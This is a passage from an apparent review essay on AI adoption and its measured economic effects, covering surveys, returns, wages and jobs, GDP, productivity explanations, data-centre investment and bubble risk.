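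Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away. That forecast depends on benchmark scores continuing to track the ability to do research. The assessment can't test this, because it uses the scores to measure progress. If Anthropic had trained its models more heavily on benchmark-like tasks since October 2025, the index would have risen faster even if the models' usefulness to researchers had grown at the same pace as before. The redacted evidence may rule that out, but METR's controlled trials, in which people had to finish real tasks, have not yet measured an effect close to tenfold.

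## Use, returns and investment across the economy

If AI speeds up people's work nearly as much as they say it does, the gains should eventually appear in company profits, wages and national output. They have been hard to find there. About half of American employees now use AI at work at least occasionally, but most companies report no effect on profit, and economists disagree about whether national productivity figures show any effect.

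### How many businesses and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau has the most representative figures for businesses. It surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

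These figures depend heavily on the wording of the survey question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces how that wording changed. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully say no. The bureau then changed the question to ask about use "in any of its business functions". About 12% of businesses with 250 or more employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Much of that increase probably came from the new wording.

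Growth since then is easier to trust. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a national rate of 19.8% in early May 2026, so it rose by about five points in roughly six months. But in October an executive order made the bureau change the question again, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The latest figure probably includes some answers from business owners who were confused by the new wording.

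Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of American businesses using the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, and a McKinsey respondent at a company with 50,000 employees can say yes even if only one department uses AI. The Census figure is lower partly because most American businesses are very small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which used Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers. More than half of the adopters used it in three or fewer functions.

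The polling firm Gallup asks employees instead. *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of Gallup's workplace polls, reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, 32% a few times a week and 16% every day. A year earlier, 45% used it at least a few times a year and 10% every day, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, based on a sample of 23,068. In Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they need.

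Even people who use AI regularly may spend little time on it each week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds of them used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during that time, they would get an extra 1.5 hours' worth of work done, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

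### Effects on profit

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 and weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. It found that 37% of respondents credited AI with some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year before. About 6% both credited it with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant, and that share had not changed either.

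To say whether AI has affected profit, a manager has to guess what profit would have been without it, which no company's accounts record. An enthusiastic manager may overestimate AI's contribution, while another may overlook many small savings. The previous survey presumably had similar errors, so the lack of change is more informative than the 37% itself, although a sample of this size could miss a rise of two or three points in the share reporting profits from AI. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond pilots to wider use rose from 38% to 44%.

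Meanwhile 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Cost may explain part of the gap between workers' gains and company profits, since about a fifth said the expense of running AI had limited their use of it. Some of the gains may also go to customers or come from another company's lost revenue. Almost a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents let them build it themselves. That saves those organisations money, but software companies lose sales, so profits across the economy need not rise.

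Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. But the executives predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%. Such predictions have overshot before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many people expected AI to shrink their workforce as reported a year later that it had.

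*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), another survey of American executives, found that measured gains lagged behind the ones executives perceived. The gains also seemed to come more from new products and extra demand than from cutting costs. If so, they may take longer to appear than cost savings would, because a company has to wait for customers to buy a new product.

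### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most quoted statistic about returns comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's NANDA project. The report said that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". Many people now repeat the 95% figure as "95% of AI pilots fail".

The report describes the remaining 5% in at least three different ways: as organisations that got a return, as pilots that were earning millions, and as companies that had put a custom or specialised AI tool into everyday use. The third has the clearest basis. About 60% of the companies had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put the tool into use. Most of the companies in the 95% had therefore never run a pilot, and one in four companies that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. The headline figure also leaves out general-purpose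 tools such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of companies had deployed.

Other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with a 5% success rate. BigDATAwire notes that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal ones 33%. These percentages must describe a different group of projects. BigDATAwire also criticizes the report for barely explaining how it calculated the headline figure, and for counting a pilot with modest benefits as a failure if profits did not rise measurably.

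The sample was small and self-selected. According to the report, the researchers conducted interviews at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders they met at industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. Fortune (2025), whose article made the statistic famous, instead described 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. msukhareva, writing in the newsletter *AI Realist*, considers the method sound but limited, and argues that the report was framed to promote NANDA's standard for connecting AI agents.

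The method supports only the conclusion that, in the first half of 2025, about one in twenty of the companies that agreed to take part had earned a measurable profit from AI tools built for a particular job. McKinsey's larger survey is compatible with this, since about one in twenty of its respondents reported a large effect on earnings. Neither survey shows that the remaining companies got no benefit.

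### Wages, hours and jobs

Payroll and tax records avoid the problem of people misjudging their own gains. The best-known study to use them is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including teachers, accountants and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how the earnings of users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT's release.

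A study of chatbot use at work found no difference in pay or recorded hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, far less than the doubling or tripling of speed that some technical workers report. A workplace could absorb a saving that small without changing anyone's contract.

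The Danish result is strong evidence that early chatbots did not transform ordinary jobs. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because an employer could get more work from the same staff without raising their pay. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before companies began using agents for long tasks.

American evidence from 2026 is slightly less reassuring for workers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds small and mixed effects on the labour market, with some sign of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports an August 2026 finding by Stanford researchers that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would otherwise have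 been. A year earlier, the same Stanford laboratory had estimated a 13% relative decline, using records from the payroll company ADP.

The Danish and Stanford findings can both be true. A firm can stop hiring junior programmers without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff, so a study of people already in work will largely miss the change. But the occupations most exposed to AI include many technology jobs, and technology companies also cut back because they had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose. Researchers can only partly separate these effects from those of AI.

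Layoff announcements are a poor substitute for such records. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Companies also choose which reason to give, and adopting AI sounds better to shareholders than falling sales. Lichtenberg reports that announced job cuts attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people is unlikely to have changed that much in five months.

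### National output

AI affects GDP in two ways. Building data centres adds to demand immediately, whether or not anyone finds a use for them. Workers who produce more with AI add to what the economy can supply, and only this second effect is evidence that AI is useful.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the first with a model the Federal Reserve uses for its forecasts. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, mostly computers, which add nothing to American output. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP (1.3 × 0.25), and the model gives the same figure after including knock-on effects and interest rates. The rise in share prices that accompanied the building made people richer and more willing to spend, and including this effect brings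 the total to about 0.6%.

Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues are more doubtful about AI's effect so far, and attribute most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually.

### Why the measured effects are small

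A rough formula shows where a large gain could get lost:

gain in output ≈ u × g × r

Here u is the share of all working hours in which people use AI, g is how much more they get done in those hours, and r is the share of the extra capacity they turn into something of value. If people use AI in 5% of working hours, get 25% more done in those hours and turn 80% of the gain into something of value, output rises by 1% (0.05 × 0.25 × 0.8). Spread over four years, that is a quarter of a point a year, too little to detect in growth figures that often vary by more than that for other reasons.

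Sceptics usually say that g is small because AI's capability is overstated. They argue that AI looks good in demonstrations, but in practice people spend the time they save checking for mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on u. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to reorganise their work around those products are separate processes, and that the last is slow. Hospitals and banks have good reason to be cautious, and regulators often require them to be. Electricity is the standard precedent. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the change was complete only in the 1940s. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor,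 but gained much more when they redesigned the building around many small motors.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a third explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), that statisticians don't count some of the investment a major new technology requires. A company adopting one has to retrain its staff and change how it works, and the national accounts don't include the value of that work. Suppose a company with 100 workers makes 100 units a year, then puts five of the workers on reorganising it for AI. Output drops to 95, and productivity seems to have fallen by 5%. The next year all 100 workers are back at their usual jobs and make 110 units, so productivity seems to have jumped by 16%. Both figures are misleading, because output per worker in those usual jobs rose by 10%, from 1 unit to 1.1. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter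 J.

All three explanations predict small effects today, but they differ about which companies gain and when.

| Explanation | Companies that use AI most heavily | The whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is overstated | Gain little, even after years of practice | Productivity stays flat as use grows |
| Diffusion is slow | Already gain a lot | Productivity rises gradually, in step with use |
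| Gains lag investment | Show weak results while they reorganise, then surge | Productivity dips or stalls, then rises faster than use |

The usage surveys fit slow diffusion best. If executives use AI for an hour and a half a week and only one employee in six uses it daily, we should expect small national effects even from a very capable technology. Evidence on heavy users is thinner. McKinsey's most successful respondents more often worked for companies that had redesigned their work around AI, but well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. The strongest case for large gains is inside the AI laboratories, whose engineers use the best models all day, but it rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

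Some evidence also fits the J-curve. Federal Reserve researchers attributed the gap between perceived and measured gains to "delayed output realizations", according to Fortune (2026), and researchers at the San Francisco Fed compared the present to the mid-1990s, when the internet's effect did not yet show in the data. Economists can misread such periods. In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that information technology was already producing a productivity boom at the time. Brynjolfsson, in Wells (2026), *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, still expects potentially "massive" gains from AI.

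Defenders of AI can use the J-curve to explain away any amount of disappointment unless someone says how long the dip will last. Researchers could test it on companies that reorganised in 2024 and 2025. If those companies are still no more productive than their competitors by the end of the decade, the sceptics will have the better explanation.

Slow diffusion can also reflect limited capability. A hospital may hold back from using AI because its managers are conservative, or because the software misses things a doctor would catch. Only the first reason leaves the sceptic's case unchanged. AI is at least spreading faster than electricity did. Daily use among American employees rose by six percentage points in the latest year of Gallup's figures, and at that pace half of them would use AI every day by about 2032.

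People often overlook the third term in the formula, r. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* pointed out in 2026 that some estimates assume workers put all the time they save to good use. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may fill the time with low-value work or go home. Going home early is a real benefit, but GDP does not record it.

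### Spending, revenue and falling prices

Investors are betting on much larger effects than economists have measured. Five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time would exceed the cash their businesses generate. Planned projects imply about $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would be larger than the booms in canals, railways, electrification or telecommunications.

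AI developers' revenue is much smaller but has grown very fast. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. A share sale in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion, or about 25 times its annualised revenue for that year. That price makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly for years and some of it eventually becomes profit. Furman calculates that seven of the listed companies most involved in building AI account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared.

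Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computers and related equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty, the owner has to earn about $6.2 billion a year to recover that cost, before paying for electricity or staff. If newer chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, the figure rises to about $9.8 billion. A two-year difference in how long the equipment stays useful can therefore decide whether the project makes money.

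Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Falling prices help customers and speed up adoption, but a developer soon earns almost nothing from any one level of ability unless people use vastly more of it. To keep its prices up, the developer has to keep training better models, which costs more money.

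### Whether the boom is a bubble

The case for a bubble rests mainly on how companies now finance the boom. Until recently they built data centres with their own profits, so a mistake would have cost only their shareholders. Now they increasingly rent from developers who borrow the money, often through separate companies set up for a single project. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements increase debt and make it harder to see who will bear the losses. If an AI company does not renew its lease, the lenders may be left with a building full of outdated chips and no other tenant of that size. The flat returns in McKinsey's survey suggest that many final customers are not yet earning enough from AI to justify paying much more for it.

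Strong demand is the first argument against calling the boom a hype cycle. Google's cloud business grew by 63% and Amazon's by 28% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*. Earlier busts, by contrast, left empty offices and unused cable. Carollo and colleagues report that prices of memory chips and other inputs have surged because suppliers cannot keep up. Most of the largest investors also have very profitable older businesses, unlike the internet start-ups of 1999. But some of this demand is less solid than it looks, because AI developers are among the biggest buyers of cloud computing and pay for part of it with investors' money. High chip prices show only that companies are rushing to build.

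A crash would probably be less damaging than its size suggests. Furman's simulation implies that if the data-centre boom ended and the AI gains in share prices vanished, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. But the simulation mostly just reverses the boom's effects, and does not include a chain of defaults on the debts that worry Van Nieuwerburgh.

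A crash in AI share prices would be weak evidence about the technology unless we knew what caused it. Suppose investors expect a company's AI revenue to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in five years, and it reaches only $60 billion. The share price may collapse even though customers are spending six times as much. A crash would support the sceptics' view of capability if it happened because businesses had cancelled their subscriptions after finding the tools unreliable, but not if the cause was a rise in interest rates, too many data centres or a price war.

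Technical progress can even make share prices fall. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to develop. Investors feared that the world would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.
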